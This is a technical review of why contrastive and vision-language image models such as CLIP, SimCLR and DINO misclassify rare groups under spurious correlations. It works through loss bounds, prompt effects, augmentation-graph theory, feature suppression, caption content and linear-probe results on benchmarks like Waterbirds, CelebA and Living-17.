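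The proof pairs every image in one group with every image in another. The difference between the groups' average losses can't exceed the average difference within these pairs. Within a pair, the scores can differ by at most B times the distance between the embeddings, and the losses by at most C₁ times that. Averaging over the pairs gives the first term. The second term allows for the chance that the sample misrepresents the groups. The gap between the worst group and the class average is a weighted average of differences between groups, so the same limit applies to it.

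If the alignment loss is small and the groups have enough examples, the bound keeps the loss gap small. A large alignment loss does not imply a large gap, because it only loosens the bound and the gap could still be zero.

The bound is loose because it uses the full length of the weights instead of their component along the attribute direction. In the first two rows of the earlier table, the mean scores of the two same-class groups differ by 2βq, which is 0.10 with the first prompts and 0.60 with the second. Even when computed from only the distance between group means, the bound allows differences of 0.91 and 1.00, so it barely distinguishes a classifier that ignores the background from one that fails because of it.

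The bound is even looser in realistic zero-shot settings. At a temperature of 0.01, the scores are 100 times the cosine similarities. With class embeddings 0.63 apart and an alignment loss of 0.9, the first term would allow a loss gap of about 57. By comparison, an image misclassified by a margin of 0.02 in cosine similarity has a cross-entropy loss of only about 2.1.

The sampling term is also large for small groups. For the 56 waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds training set, this term alone is 73% of the largest possible loss at 95% confidence. The sampling step also strictly requires a classifier that was not fitted to those examples. Zero-shot classification can meet that requirement, but the trained networks in *Correct-N-Contrast* do not.

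The bound compares groups within a class, so it doesn't cover failures of a whole class. Zhang and colleagues extend it to all classes by dividing the average loss by the rarest class's share of the data. Waterbirds make up about 23% of the Waterbirds benchmark's training set, so the loss on them could be about 4.3 times the average even if all their embeddings were identical.

*Correct-N-Contrast* reports a case where reducing the distance between groups didn't improve accuracy. Its method pulls same-class images together and pushes apart images of different classes that a first network confuses. The paper compares this method with training a network to minimise the alignment loss directly, without the pushing. On Waterbirds, the direct approach cut the alignment loss by a further 64%, but the results didn't improve.

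The accuracies for that comparison appear to contain an error. The table lists 82.3% on average and 88.9% on the worst group, but worst-group accuracy can't exceed the average. Zhang and colleagues write that their full method, with 90.9% on average and 88.5% on the worst group, did better on both measures, which would be true if the comparison's two figures were swapped. Worst-group accuracy would then have fallen by about six points as the groups moved closer together.

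The paper's estimates of the information in the embeddings suggest why. Direct minimisation left less information about the class and far more about the background than the full method did. In the additive model, pulling all the embeddings together can shrink α as well as β, and the condition depends on both.

### Attribute content in the class prompts

For zero-shot classification, the additive model is close to the one that *Zero-Shot Robustification of Zero-Shot Models* (Adila, Shin and colleagues, 2024) uses to explain its method, RoboShot. The paper treats every image or prompt embedding as a weighted sum of orthogonal concept vectors. Harmful concepts correspond to spurious attributes, helpful concepts correspond to the class, and benign concepts have random weights that average to zero.

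Their example is a landbird over water. With "land" as the exact opposite of "water" and "landbird" as the opposite of "waterbird", the embeddings are

image = 0.7 water + 0.3 landbird

"waterbird" prompt = 0.4 water + 0.6 waterbird

"landbird" prompt = 0.4 land + 0.6 landbird

The image scores 0.28 − 0.18 = +0.10 with "waterbird" and −0.10 with "landbird", so the classifier wrongly labels it a waterbird. In the earlier notation, α = 0.3, β = 0.7, p = 1.2 and q = 0.8, and the margin is 0.36 − 0.56 = −0.20. If the prompts contained 0.2 of the background instead of 0.4, the margin would be +0.08 and the classifier would label the image correctly.

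RoboShot instead changes the image embedding. It asks a language model for spurious differences between the classes, embeds the answers, and removes the resulting direction. Adila and colleagues give an example with an imperfect direction, 0.9 water + 0.1 landbird. Removing it leaves −0.02 water and 0.22 landbird, which is enough to correct the prediction. A second step increases the embedding's component along a helpful direction.

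If embeddings have the assumed structure, the correction provably leaves less of a harmful concept when the language model's answers identify that concept more precisely. In the limit of perfect answers, it removes the harmful concept entirely and doubles the weight of a helpful one. The theorems don't establish that a given CLIP error arises from this structure. A "harmful" concept is also harmful only for some images, since a water background raises the margin for a waterbird.

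Direct evidence that q isn't zero comes from Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*, who compared prompts that describe a class with prompts that describe an attribute:

| Class prompt | Cosine with attribute prompts |
|---|---|
| Landbird | 0.75 land, 0.66 water |
| Waterbird | 0.65 land, 0.70 water |
| Dark hair | 0.83 male, 0.78 female |
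| Blond hair | 0.77 male, 0.85 female |

Prompts for photographs have a lot in common, so only their differences are informative. Going from "landbird" to "waterbird" shifts the text embedding by 0.14 towards water and away from land. For hair colour, the shift towards "female" is 0.13. The first result might partly reflect spelling, because "waterbird" and "landbird" contain the names of the backgrounds. The hair prompts have no such overlap with "male" and "female", but the shift is nearly as large.

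Chuang and colleagues infer from these numbers that the classifier uses the spurious directions. Whether it does also depends on how much the images vary along those directions, and on whether the direction from "land" to "water" in the text matches the corresponding direction among images. A better test is to edit only the text, which they also did. Their best version raised worst-group accuracy without changing any distance between images.

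Differences between papers also suggest that prompts affect worst-group accuracy. For zero-shot classification of Waterbirds with CLIP ViT-L/14, Zhang and Ré report a worst-group accuracy of 25.7%, Adila and colleagues 27.3%, and Chuang and colleagues 45.3%. If all three used OpenAI's released weights, the image embeddings were essentially the same, so most of the 20-point spread would have to come from the prompts, although image preprocessing could contribute.

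According to a theorem in *SAGE* (2025), a prediction may shift towards the wrong class when the image, the wrong class prompt and a description of the spurious attribute are all similar to each other. *SAGE* recommends choosing the prompt template that separates the classes most, which requires no knowledge of the attribute. In the worked example, this could select the prompts that fail. If separation is measured as the average absolute score difference on a test set with balanced groups, it is 0.30 for those prompts and 0.27 for the ones that work, because background content also separates the classes.

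### Naming the attribute in the prompt

Zhang and Ré's group prompts helped a great deal on the subclass datasets, but the results are inconsistent on Waterbirds, where there are four such prompts and the best-matching prompt determines the class. ALIGN and AltCLIP in the table are other models with an image encoder and a text encoder.

| Model | Source | Worst group, plain prompts | Worst group, background named |
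|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50 | Zhang and Ré | 36.6% | 55.9% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Zhang and Ré | 25.7% | 27.4% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | Adila and colleagues | 27.9% | 43.5% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Adila and colleagues | 27.3% | 10.4% |
| ALIGN | Adila and colleagues | 50.3% | 5.8% |
| AltCLIP | Adila and colleagues | 35.8% | 29.4% |

The additive model suggests why this isn't a reliable fix. Suppose the class word contributes ±P along the class direction and also ±k along the attribute direction, because "waterbird" itself suggests water. Naming the background adds ±Q along the attribute direction. For a waterbird on land, the best match within each class will be the prompt that mentions land. Both classes then gain the same βQ, which cancels. The comparison that remains is

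αP against βk

which is the same as with plain prompts. The named background has no effect on the choice, and the association carried by the class word is still there. Any real improvement or harm must come from text embeddings that are not simple sums, for example if "on a land background" weakens the suggestion of water in "waterbird", or if one of the four prompts matches nearly every image.

*Prompting is a Double-Edged Sword* (Setlur, Garg and colleagues, 2024) tests several prompt wordings on two image and two text datasets. It reports that worst-group accuracy changed by less than 1%, but its table shows larger changes. Asking for the class and the attribute jointly lowered worst-group accuracy by 2.0 points on Waterbirds and 5.0 on CivilComments. Telling the model to ignore the attribute raised it by 9.0 points on CelebA and lowered it by 6.4 on CivilComments. It would be fairer to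 say that changing the wording had no consistent benefit.

The models predicted the attribute very well when asked for it alone. On Waterbirds, where the attribute is the background, worst-group accuracy was 90.6% for the background and 59.4% for the type of bird.

To explain the contrast, Setlur and colleagues analyse a simplified form of CLIP's training. Each image has a noisy feature that depends on the class, a clean feature that equals the attribute, and irrelevant noise. Each caption names either a class or an attribute value. If nearly all waterbirds appear on water, the images captioned "waterbird" and those captioned "water" are almost the same. The best text encoder in this setting gives the two captions identical embeddings. When the class feature is noisy, the image encoder puts most of its weight on the attribute.

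The classifier for birds is then the same function as the classifier for backgrounds. It classifies almost every background correctly, so it misclassifies almost every bird in the minority groups. The class and the attribute shift their features by equal amounts here (α = β), and the failure comes from the noise and the captions rather than an unusually large distance between groups.

This is too extreme as a description of CLIP. If the two classifiers were identical, a background accuracy of at least 90.6% in every group would mean an accuracy below 10% on minority birds, but Setlur and colleagues measured 59.4%. The prompts that Chuang and colleagues compared also overlap only partly. One likely reason is that web captions often name an animal and its surroundings together, while the captions in the theorem never do. A milder version, in which the text encoder partly merges the two meanings,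 would fit the data better.

### Subclasses and a single class embedding

Subclass groups don't fit the ±1 scheme, because no single direction separates gorillas from gibbons and also one kind of bear from another. Each subclass has its own offset from the class mean. Even without a spurious correlation, a subclass fails if its offset puts it closer to another class embedding than to its own. Living-17 has 68 subclasses, and each can be confused with 16 other classes, so there are 1,088 comparisons that can go wrong.

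Moayeri, Rabbat and colleagues (2024) argue in *Embracing Diversity* that wrong predictions come from using one vector for a whole class. The standard method averages the embeddings of 80 prompts per class, which gives a vector that best describes a typical member. They found that CLIP recognises 97.3% of typical pears, but only 45.2% of peeled ones and 30.3% of puréed ones. Its accuracy is 84.5% on typical foxes and 52.0% on Arctic foxes, which can look more like a typical wolf than a typical fox.

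They also found a strong negative correlation between an ImageNet class's accuracy and the variance of its image embeddings, across several models. This supports a link between spread and error, but the variance includes all differences within a class, even those unrelated to any subclass. Classes that are hard for other reasons, such as poor labels, might also have more varied embeddings.

When Moayeri and colleagues added the relevant attribute to the class name, CLIP distinguished most subgroups from other classes more precisely. Adding "molten" to "cake" raised average precision, a measure of how well the matching images rank above the rest, by more than 40 points. The image embeddings were the same in both cases, so the plain class name lacked information that the images contained.

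A single vector per class can still work. Comparing an image with one vector per class gives linear boundaries. Moayeri and colleagues draw the fox and wolf problem on a circle, where a straight line can't separate the classes, but 768 dimensions leave much more room. Linear boundaries could divide the 68 subclass means of Living-17 into any 17 classes unless the means happened to line up in a special way, though individual images scatter around them. Zhang and Ré's linear probe also uses one vector per class, and with CLIP ViT-L/14 it reached 84.0% on the worst subclass, compared with 4.0% for zero-shot classification. The larger problem there is that the class name gives a poor vector.

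A user without labelled images can't train a better vector, so several prompts per class may still be the practical answer. How the classifier combines them matters. Averaging an image's similarities to many prompts is the same as comparing it with one averaged prompt:

(1/n) Σ (tⱼ · u) = ((1/n) Σ tⱼ) · u

Moayeri and colleagues instead average only the 16 highest similarities for each class, so an Arctic fox can score well as a fox by matching a few descriptions closely. Zhang and Ré's prompts that name the subclass work the same way. With ViT-L/14, they raised worst-group accuracy on Living-17 from 4.0% to 48.0%, while naming the background on Waterbirds raised it by 1.7 points. The phrase "on a land background" describes something that both kinds of bird can share, so it doesn't give the classifier a new description of the animal as a word like "gibbon" does.

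## Why would pretraining separate members of the same class?

CLIP's pretraining doesn't involve classes. For each image, one caption in the batch is right and all the others are wrong, including the captions of other waterbirds. SimCLR, a much-studied method that uses only images, does the same with two randomly altered copies of one photograph in place of a photograph and its caption. In both methods, known as contrastive learning, the loss for one image is

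−log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / Σ exp(sⱼ/τ) ]

where s⁺ is the image's cosine similarity to its match, the sum runs over all the candidates including the match, and τ is a temperature.

Any feature that helps match an image to its caption lowers the contrastive loss, and the background is often such a feature. Suppose a batch contains ten captions about waterbirds, nine of which mention water and one a forest. For the photograph of the bird in the forest, an embedding that captures only the kind of bird leaves ten equally good candidates, so the loss is at least ln 10, or about 2.3. If the embedding also captures the background, only one candidate remains and the loss can fall almost to zero. The model can therefore lower its loss by separating this bird from the other waterbirds.

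*Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (2021) proves that, for any given feature, an encoder that ignores it and an encoder that distinguishes its values can both reach the minimum loss. The encoder that ignores it can use other features to identify the match. The features a model learns must therefore depend on the data, the network and how training forms matching pairs, as well as the loss.

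### The augmentation graph

The most developed theory concerns the matching pairs. Image-only methods make them with augmentations, which are random changes such as crops, colour shifts and blurring. *Connect, Not Collapse* (Shen, Jones and colleagues, 2022) notes that a crop may keep as little as 8% of an image. A crop that small may show only water, so it could have come from a photo of a waterbird or a landbird. In the theory, these overlaps form a graph whose nodes are augmented images. The strength of the connection between two nodes is the probability that both come from the same original.

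In the simplest version, each group is a single node. Here is an invented case for Waterbirds, in which only the relative sizes matter:

| | Waterbird, water | Waterbird, land | Landbird, water | Landbird, land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird, water | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Waterbird, land | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Landbird, water | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Landbird, land | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

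Two groups have a connection of 0.30 if they share only a background, 0.10 if they share only a class, and 0.05 if they share neither.

Shen and colleagues analyse a contrastive loss that is easier to handle than SimCLR's:

−2 E[f(x) · f(x⁺)] + E[(f(x) · f(x′))²]

Here f(x) is the embedding, x⁺ is a match for x, and x′ is a random image. Minimising this loss makes the dot products of the embeddings match the table of connections as closely as possible, up to a constant factor. A pattern assigns a value to each group, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which the table rescales it. If the embedding has fewer coordinates than there are groups, the best choice keeps the patterns with the largest eigenvalues.

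Take the pattern that is +1 for both water groups and −1 for both land groups. Multiplying the table by it gives every water group 0.50 + 0.30 − 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.65, and every land group −0.65. The eigenvalue for background is therefore 0.65. All four patterns follow in the same way:

| Pattern | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| Same value for every group | 0.95 |
| Water against land | 0.65 |
| Waterbird against landbird | 0.25 |
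| Usual pairings against rare ones | 0.15 |

With three coordinates, the embedding keeps the first three patterns. Each coordinate is plus or minus the square root of its eigenvalue, so waterbirds on water and on land are 2√0.65 = 1.61 apart, while waterbirds and landbirds on the same background are only 2√0.25 = 1.00 apart. A waterbird on land has a cosine similarity of 0.73 with landbirds on land and 0.30 with waterbirds on water. Zhang and Ré describe this geometry, and it arises here even though all four groups are equally common.

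A linear classifier can still recover both background and class, because each has its own coordinate. A classifier trained only on land images has to use the class coordinate, since the background never varies, so it also gets the water images right. A classifier trained only on the usual pairings gets both rare groups wrong, because α² and β² in the additive model are the eigenvalues 0.25 and 0.65, which fail the condition α² > β².

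Background separates the groups more than class does when images that share only a background are more strongly connected than images that share only a class (0.30 against 0.10). The embedding still keeps the class coordinate if images that share only a class are more strongly connected than images that share neither (0.10 against 0.05). If the 0.10 fell to 0.03, the eigenvalue for class would be 0.18 and the eigenvalue for usual against rare pairings of class and background would be 0.22, so the embedding would keep the pairing coordinate instead of the class coordinate. A classifier trained on land images would then get every water image wrong.

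Same-class groups stay apart even when class is the stronger connection. Swapping the 0.30 and the 0.10 makes it so and swaps the two eigenvalues, but the same-class groups are still 1.00 apart. This distance comes largely from the 0.50 within each group, because a crop usually resembles other crops from its own group most. This could explain why a model separates gibbons from gorillas without any spurious attribute.

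### How much depends on the simplifications

Shen and colleagues call their setup "highly stylized". It assumes all groups are equally common and the connections are perfectly symmetrical. They also prove a version of their result with many images per group and random connections, but the symmetry remains. The theory also places no limit on what the encoder can compute, whereas real networks learn some features more easily than others.

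*Beyond Separability* (HaoChen, Wei and colleagues, 2022) drops the symmetry assumption. It requires that connections within each group are much stronger than those between groups, and that across backgrounds, images of the same class connect more strongly than images of different classes. How strongly different classes connect on the same background doesn't matter for this comparison. In a simplified version of the proof, the classifier compares how likely a random walk along the connections is to reach labelled images of each class from a new image. The classifier still transfers even if the embeddings of the two backgrounds are far apart.

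Their theorem assumes that same-class connections across backgrounds are about eight times as strong as different-class ones. In the example above, they are twice as strong. Because the condition is sufficient but not necessary, the example isn't a counterexample, though the theorem gives no guarantee for it.

How far apart the groups end up also depends on the loss. HaoChen and colleagues use a generalised form:

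E‖f(x) − f(x⁺)‖² + σ ‖E[f(x) f(x)ᵀ] − I‖²

The term weighted by σ pushes all coordinates to vary equally. Let λ be a coordinate's eigenvalue divided by the largest eigenvalue, which is 0.95 in the example. At the minimum of the loss, that coordinate has a variance of 1 − (1 − λ)/σ. At σ = 1, which gives the loss of Shen and colleagues, the variances are 0.68 for background and 0.26 for class. With the same data and augmentations, they are 0.97 and 0.93 at σ = 10, and the distance between backgrounds is only 2% larger than the distance between classes. The theory's prediction that both features stay readable is therefore more robust than its prediction that background dominates.

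A test on Living-17 supports the first prediction. HaoChen and colleagues pretrained a network on unlabelled images of all the subclasses, then trained classifiers on labels for half of the subclasses and tested them on the other half. Chance accuracy is about 6%. An ordinary linear probe scored 54.7%, a classifier built from the mean embedding of each class scored 67.4%, and one that also gave more weight to directions with high variance scored 72.0%. Much of the class information carries over to the other subclasses, but accuracy on the same embeddings varies by about 17 points depending on the classifier.

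Shen and colleagues compared directions in embeddings from SwAV, an image-only method that assigns crops to clusters. The direction that separates classes had an average cosine below 0.02 with the direction that separates domains (subclass sets or image styles). This result is not very informative, because two random directions in 2,000 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about that size. More informatively, class directions learned separately in two domains had a cosine of 0.40 on Living-17 and 0.19 on DomainNet, a collection of photographs, sketches, paintings and clip art. Both values are well above chance but far from 1, the value in the four-group model.

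### Connections in real images

The connections cannot be measured directly from a dataset, so Shen and colleagues estimate them by training a classifier to tell augmented images of two groups apart. They use its error rate as the strength of the connection, and an error of 50% would mean that the groups are indistinguishable. Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Views Can Be Deceiving*, applied the same procedure to datasets with spurious attributes. In the table, "attribute" includes the subclass set for Living-17 and the style for DomainNet.

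| Dataset | Source | Share only the attribute | Share only the class | Share neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Hamidieh and colleagues | 10.4% | 3.7% | 2.8% |
| Coloured digits | Hamidieh and colleagues | 31.6% | 8.3% | 6.8% |
| MetaShift | Hamidieh and colleagues | 16.3% | 13.6% | 5.0% |
| Waterbirds | Hamidieh and colleagues | 25.3% | 11.2% | 7.8% |
| Living-17 | Shen and colleagues | 21.4% | 36.6% | 19.6% |
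| DomainNet, network trained from scratch | Shen and colleagues | 32.9% | 27.4% | 25.1% |
| DomainNet, fine-tuned CLIP | Shen and colleagues | 1.4% | 4.6% | 0.5% |

Using these errors as the connections, with 50% for two samples of the same group, gives a rough estimate for Waterbirds. The eigenvalues are then 56.3 for background and 28.1 for class, so same-class groups would lie about 1.4 times as far apart as the two classes on one background, which is close to the invented example. On Living-17 the order is reversed, so a dominant attribute isn't a good explanation for failures on subclasses.

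The estimates are crude because the error also depends on how good the classifier is. On DomainNet, style looks like the stronger connection when the classifier is a network trained from scratch, but class looks stronger when it is a fine-tuned CLIP. Shen and colleagues warn that estimates from networks trained from scratch may be too high. In all seven rows, groups sharing neither property are the easiest to tell apart, which is necessary for the class coordinate to be preserved. Only the row for fine-tuned CLIP shows the factor of eight in HaoChen and colleagues' theorem, and the other ratios run from 1.1 to 2.7.

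An intervention by Shen and colleagues gives better evidence that the connections matter. They trained a classifier to distinguish the two sets of subclasses in Living-17, then pretrained only on the images it was most confident about, which are the least likely to link the two sets. Accuracy on the unlabelled set was 4 to 16 points lower than with pretraining on random subsets of the same size. Pretraining on the least confident images reduced accuracy less. The random subsets rule out the amount of data as the cause, but selecting images by confidence could also have removed other useful variety.

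Shen and colleagues also predicted accuracy for 12 pairs of DomainNet styles from ratios of the estimated connections, and the fit explained 78% of the variance. This is encouraging but not strong evidence, because they fitted two exponents to only 12 data points. The same formula explained only 21% of the variance on average for methods without this kind of pretraining.

### When one feature crowds out another

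In the four-group example, an embedding with only two coordinates would drop the class, because 0.25 is the third-largest eigenvalue. Real embeddings have hundreds of coordinates, but real images also have many more features to encode. When an embedding loses one feature because it encodes another instead, researchers call it feature suppression. This is worse than separation, because a linear probe can't recover a class that the embedding doesn't contain.

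Chen, Luo and Li (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, built datasets to test for it. In one, each image contains two handwritten digits on a canvas of 112 × 112 pixels. One digit is always 20 pixels wide, while the width of the other varies between datasets. They pretrained a ResNet-18 with SimCLR at two temperatures, then trained a linear probe to recognise the small digit shown alone:

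| Width of the other digit | SimCLR, τ = 0.05 | SimCLR, τ = 0.2 | Supervised network | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 pixels | 97.8% | 98.7% | 99.1% | 16.5% |
| 40 pixels | 96.2% | 98.3% | 99.2% | 16.6% |
| 60 pixels | 88.5% | 24.9% | 99.1% | 16.6% |
| 80 pixels | 39.9% | 20.3% | 99.0% | 16.5% |

When the other digit was large, SimCLR at τ = 0.2 learned hardly more about the small digit than a network with random weights, though it recognised the large digit with over 97% accuracy throughout. The supervised network was trained on the same images with the same augmentations and did not have this problem, so the small digit wasn't too hard to recognise. The two digits are uncorrelated, so suppression doesn't need a spurious correlation, only a feature that is easier to learn and identifies the match equally well.

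In another dataset, Chen and colleagues added channels of random bits to each image and kept the bits identical in both altered copies. A few bits were enough to stop contrastive training from learning usable features of the image itself. In a batch of 1,024 images, ten random bits give as many codes as there are images, so the bits nearly identify the match and learning anything else does little to reduce the loss. Each further bit would require doubling the batch size to restore the incentive to learn other features. Other contrastive losses, other batch sizes and a method that keeps a memory of earlier images didn't solve the problem.

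A third dataset consisted of ImageNet photographs overlaid with handwritten digits. As the number of distinct digits increased, the embeddings became better for recognizing digits and worse for recognizing objects. The increase barely affected supervised training on the same images.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that these images aren't fully realistic. No photograph contains a code that stays the same in every crop. A pasted background in Waterbirds is fairly similar to such a code, because it fills most of the picture and appears in nearly every crop, while a small crop can miss the bird.

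For models trained on images and text, the evidence is more indirect. *Learning the Unlearned* (2024) connects suppression with the observation that CLIP gives surprisingly high similarities to pairs of images with different content. This would happen if CLIP had dropped the features that distinguish the images, but captions that never mention those features would have the same effect.

### What captions add

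Captions change which features identify a matching image and text. *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift* (Xue, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) analyses this with linear encoders and a simplified contrastive loss. In their theory, the similarity between an image and a text is a weighted sum of products of their features. The weight for each pair of features is how strongly the image feature and the caption feature vary together across the training data.

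Their example is cows on grass. The class is y = ±1 and the background is a = ±1, and in nearly all training images the two agree. Cows vary a lot in appearance, so the image feature for the class is y plus random variation with variance σ². Grass varies very little. If captions describe everything in the image, the score for "cow" is approximately

(1 + σ²) · (class feature) +

The extra σ² comes from captions that describe the particular cow. To match each caption with its own photograph, the model has to tell one cow on grass from another, and the grass doesn't help. At σ = 1, the class gets twice the weight of the background. The theory then gives 69% accuracy on rare pairings and 81% overall, compared with a best possible overall accuracy of about 84%. Under the same assumptions, a supervised classifier gets at most a third of the rare pairings right.

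If captions contain only "cow" and "grass", the σ² disappears, the two features get equal weight, and accuracy on rare pairings falls to 50%. Describing the grass in more detail makes no difference, because it doesn't change how strongly grass is associated with cows.

This result fits poorly with the distance explanation, because the model becomes more robust by contrasting images with the captions of other images in the same class, which requires it to represent differences within the class. Whether such differences do harm depends on whether they are in the background or in features of the animal.

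The theory also doesn't predict the distances between images. Its loss depends only on similarities between images and texts, so the image encoder can stretch one direction while the text encoder shrinks it by the same factor. This changes the distances between images but not the loss. Real CLIP models rescale embeddings to length 1, which removes some of that freedom, but the theory still applies only to zero-shot errors and not to same-class similarity.

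Details about other things in the picture can help as well. If all training photographs labelled "tree" show green leaves, a classifier trained on labels may treat green as part of being a tree. A bare tree behind a wolf would correct this, provided that the caption mentions it. Xue and colleagues derive a threshold for how often captions must mention such secondary features:

threshold = [(1 + b)s² − 1 + b] / [(1 − b) b² (m − 1)]

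Here s is the strength of the spurious feature relative to the class feature, b is the relative strength of features when they appear in other classes, and 2m is the number of classes. With s = 2, b = 0.5 and m = 101, the threshold is 0.44. Accuracy under the shift is 100% if captions mention secondary features more often than that, and at most 50% if they mention them less often. A jump this sharp depends on the theory's assumptions of noiseless data and linear encoders, but it is plausible that mentioning secondary features more often improves accuracy. The threshold is lower when many classes share features and higher when the spurious feature is strong.

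Xue and colleagues tested the cow example with handwritten digits on red or blue backgrounds. The task was to separate 0–4 from 5–9, and the background matched the class in 99.5% of training images. Simulated captions named either the exact digit or only its class, and either the exact shade or only the colour. On test images with random backgrounds, contrastive training did better than supervised training when the captions were specific about the digit. Its accuracy dropped considerably when the captions were vaguer about the digit, but hardly changed when they were vaguer about the shade.

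Xue and colleagues also used real captions from two public collections, MSCOCO and Conceptual Captions, and tested on six altered versions of ImageNet. Replacing the captions with plain class labels made the models less robust, and so did removing the contrast between images and texts of the same class. The caption experiment trained only a small network on top of frozen pretrained encoders, so it is weaker evidence about what a whole CLIP model would learn. The tests measured accuracy on altered datasets, not on the worst group. Xue and colleagues also cite earlier work that attributes nearly all of CLIP's robustness to its varied training images and very little to its loss or captions. Their own results are evidence against "nearly all", but they don't establish how much captions contribute at CLIP's scale.

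### Pretraining on skewed data

If skewed pretraining data were the main cause, balancing the groups during pretraining should help. Hamidieh and colleagues tried this with SimSiam, an image-only method that pulls two copies of an image together without pushing other images away. They pretrained networks from random weights on each benchmark's skewed training set, then trained a linear probe on balanced data so that the probe itself had no reason to learn the shortcut. The table gives worst-group accuracy and how it changed under three kinds of resampling during pretraining:

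| Dataset | Original data | Match validation set | Equal groups, fewer images | Equal groups, repeated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 77.5% | −1.7 | +0.3 | +4.1 |
| Coloured digits | 75.4% | −8.7 | −10.6 | −5.3 |
| MetaShift | 42.3% | −3.8 | +3.9 | +2.7 |
| CIFAR-10 with a spurious attribute | 43.4% | −8.3 | −14.4 | −19.4 |
| Waterbirds | 48.3% | +3.0 | +0.5 | −0.3 |

Resampling lowered worst-group accuracy in nine of the 15 cases and raised it in six, so it was not a reliable remedy. This is consistent with the augmentation graph, where background can dominate even when groups are perfectly balanced. But resampling also discards or repeats images, so the test does not isolate the effect of balance. The smallest group in the standard Waterbirds training set has 56 images, so balancing the four groups without repetition would leave about 224 of 4,795. Accuracy still barely changed,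 which suggests that SimSiam was also learning little about birds from the full set.

The embeddings support that reading, since they kept information about the background but lost much of the information about the bird. Hamidieh and colleagues repeated the error measurements on the embeddings after pretraining. A classifier separating waterbirds from landbirds on the same background was wrong 44.9% of the time, close to guessing, compared with 25.3% on the augmented images themselves. Separating the two backgrounds for the same kind of bird gave an error of 9.4% on the embeddings and 11.2% on the images.

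Hamidieh and colleagues go further and claim that even with groups of equal size, a probe on such embeddings will use the spurious attribute. The four-group model doesn't imply this. A probe with labels for all four groups can't rely on the background, which gives the wrong answer for two of them, so it has to use the class coordinate, however short. The model explains failures of probes trained on balanced groups only if the class coordinate is missing or buried in noise, which is closer to suppression than to distance.

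Their remedy, LateTVG, passes one of the two copies through a version of the network whose smallest weights in the later layers are set to zero. It raised worst-group accuracy from 48.3% to 56.3% on Waterbirds and from 42.3% to 79.6% on MetaShift. On Waterbirds, the error for telling backgrounds apart within a class rose from 9.4% to 13.5%, so same-class groups became harder to separate. The error for telling the birds apart hardly changed (44.9% to 44.6%). Zeroing weights affects everything a network learns, so we can't attribute the gain only to same-class groups being harder to separate.

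### Does any of this apply to DINO?

DINO is trained only to produce matching outputs for crops of the same image, with no negative examples to push away. Any feature the crops share therefore helps reduce the loss, and they usually share the background. The theorems of Shen and colleagues and of HaoChen and colleagues concern a contrastive loss, so they don't cover DINO. However, HaoChen and colleagues point out that their loss resembles that of Barlow Twins, which also uses no negative examples.

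Experiments on related methods suggest that the problem can occur without negative examples. SimSiam, which doesn't use them, reached 48.3% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group, compared with 43.8% for SimCLR, which does. In preliminary tests, Chen and colleagues found that random bits also suppressed other features in BYOL, which, like DINO, trains one copy of a network to predict another's output. They expected the same result from clustering methods but did not test them.

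Shen and colleagues included a DINO model with its released ImageNet weights in one comparison. After fine-tuning on half of the subclasses, its accuracy on the other half was up to 3 points higher than SwAV's on Living-17 and 1.4 points lower on Entity-30, a similar benchmark with 30 classes. DINO's features therefore carry class information across subclasses about as well as SwAV's. But fine-tuning changes the embeddings, so we can't tell from this comparison how far apart the subclasses were in DINO's original embeddings.

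## Do the embeddings still hold what is needed to classify every group?

A group can fail because its embeddings contain too little information about the class, or because the classifier doesn't use the information they contain. In the first case, α in the additive model is too small compared with the scatter for any choice of weights to work. In the second, α is large enough but p and q are badly chosen. The difference matters because a new linear classifier takes minutes to train, while new embeddings require a different model.

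The obvious test is to freeze the embeddings and train a better classifier on them. Zhang and Ré trained a linear probe and a standard adapter on CLIP ResNet-50 embeddings, both with the usual objective of minimising average loss. The table shows worst-group accuracy and the largest and smallest groups in the training data.

| Dataset | Training images, larger and smaller group | Zero-shot | Linear probe | Adapter |
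|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living-17 | 1,076 and 1,009 | 6.0% | 53.3% | 70.7% |
| CIFAR-10.02 | 4,039 and 431 | 39.1% | 51.3% | 68.8% |
| Waterbirds | 1,057 and 56 | 36.6% | 7.9% | 60.8% |
| CelebA | 22,880 and 1,387 | 74.0% | 11.9% | 36.1% |

On Living-17, where the groups are nearly equal in size, the linear probe was at least 53.3% accurate on every subclass. The subclass with 6.0% zero-shot accuracy therefore gained at least 47 points from the same embeddings, which means most of its zero-shot errors came from the classifier.

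On CelebA, the linear probe raised average accuracy from 81.9% to 94.7%, but worst-group accuracy fell sharply. The embeddings still contain information about blond men, because zero-shot classification, which is also a linear classifier on these embeddings, reached 74.0% worst-group accuracy. A linear classifier that was much better for the worst group therefore existed, but training did not produce it. Blending the two classifiers raised worst-group accuracy to 85.6%, higher than either alone.

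Gender may not fully explain the collapse. Only about 15% of the training images show blond hair, so minimising average loss can bias a probe towards "not blond" for everyone. This bias would act like the constant b in the additive model, and these figures don't separate it from the effect of gender.

Unequal group sizes are not enough to cause the problem. CIFAR-10.02 has about nine images from one source for each image from the other, yet both trained classifiers still improved on zero-shot classification. This is probably because every class contains images from both sources, so the source barely helps predict the class. Classifiers do worst on a rare group when an attribute such as source also predicts the class.

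### Retraining the last layer on balanced data

The idea that a failing network may already contain what it needs predates this work on CLIP. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on versions of Waterbirds and then replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey. The network trained with the usual 95% correlation scored 73.8% on the worst group of ordinary images and 93.7% on the grey ones. With a 100% correlation, and so no rare examples at all, it scored 38.4% and 94.0%. A network that saw only grey backgrounds in training scored 95.5%, so the background had hardly stopped the others from learning about birds. (All of them started from ImageNet weights, which may have supplied much of that knowledge.)

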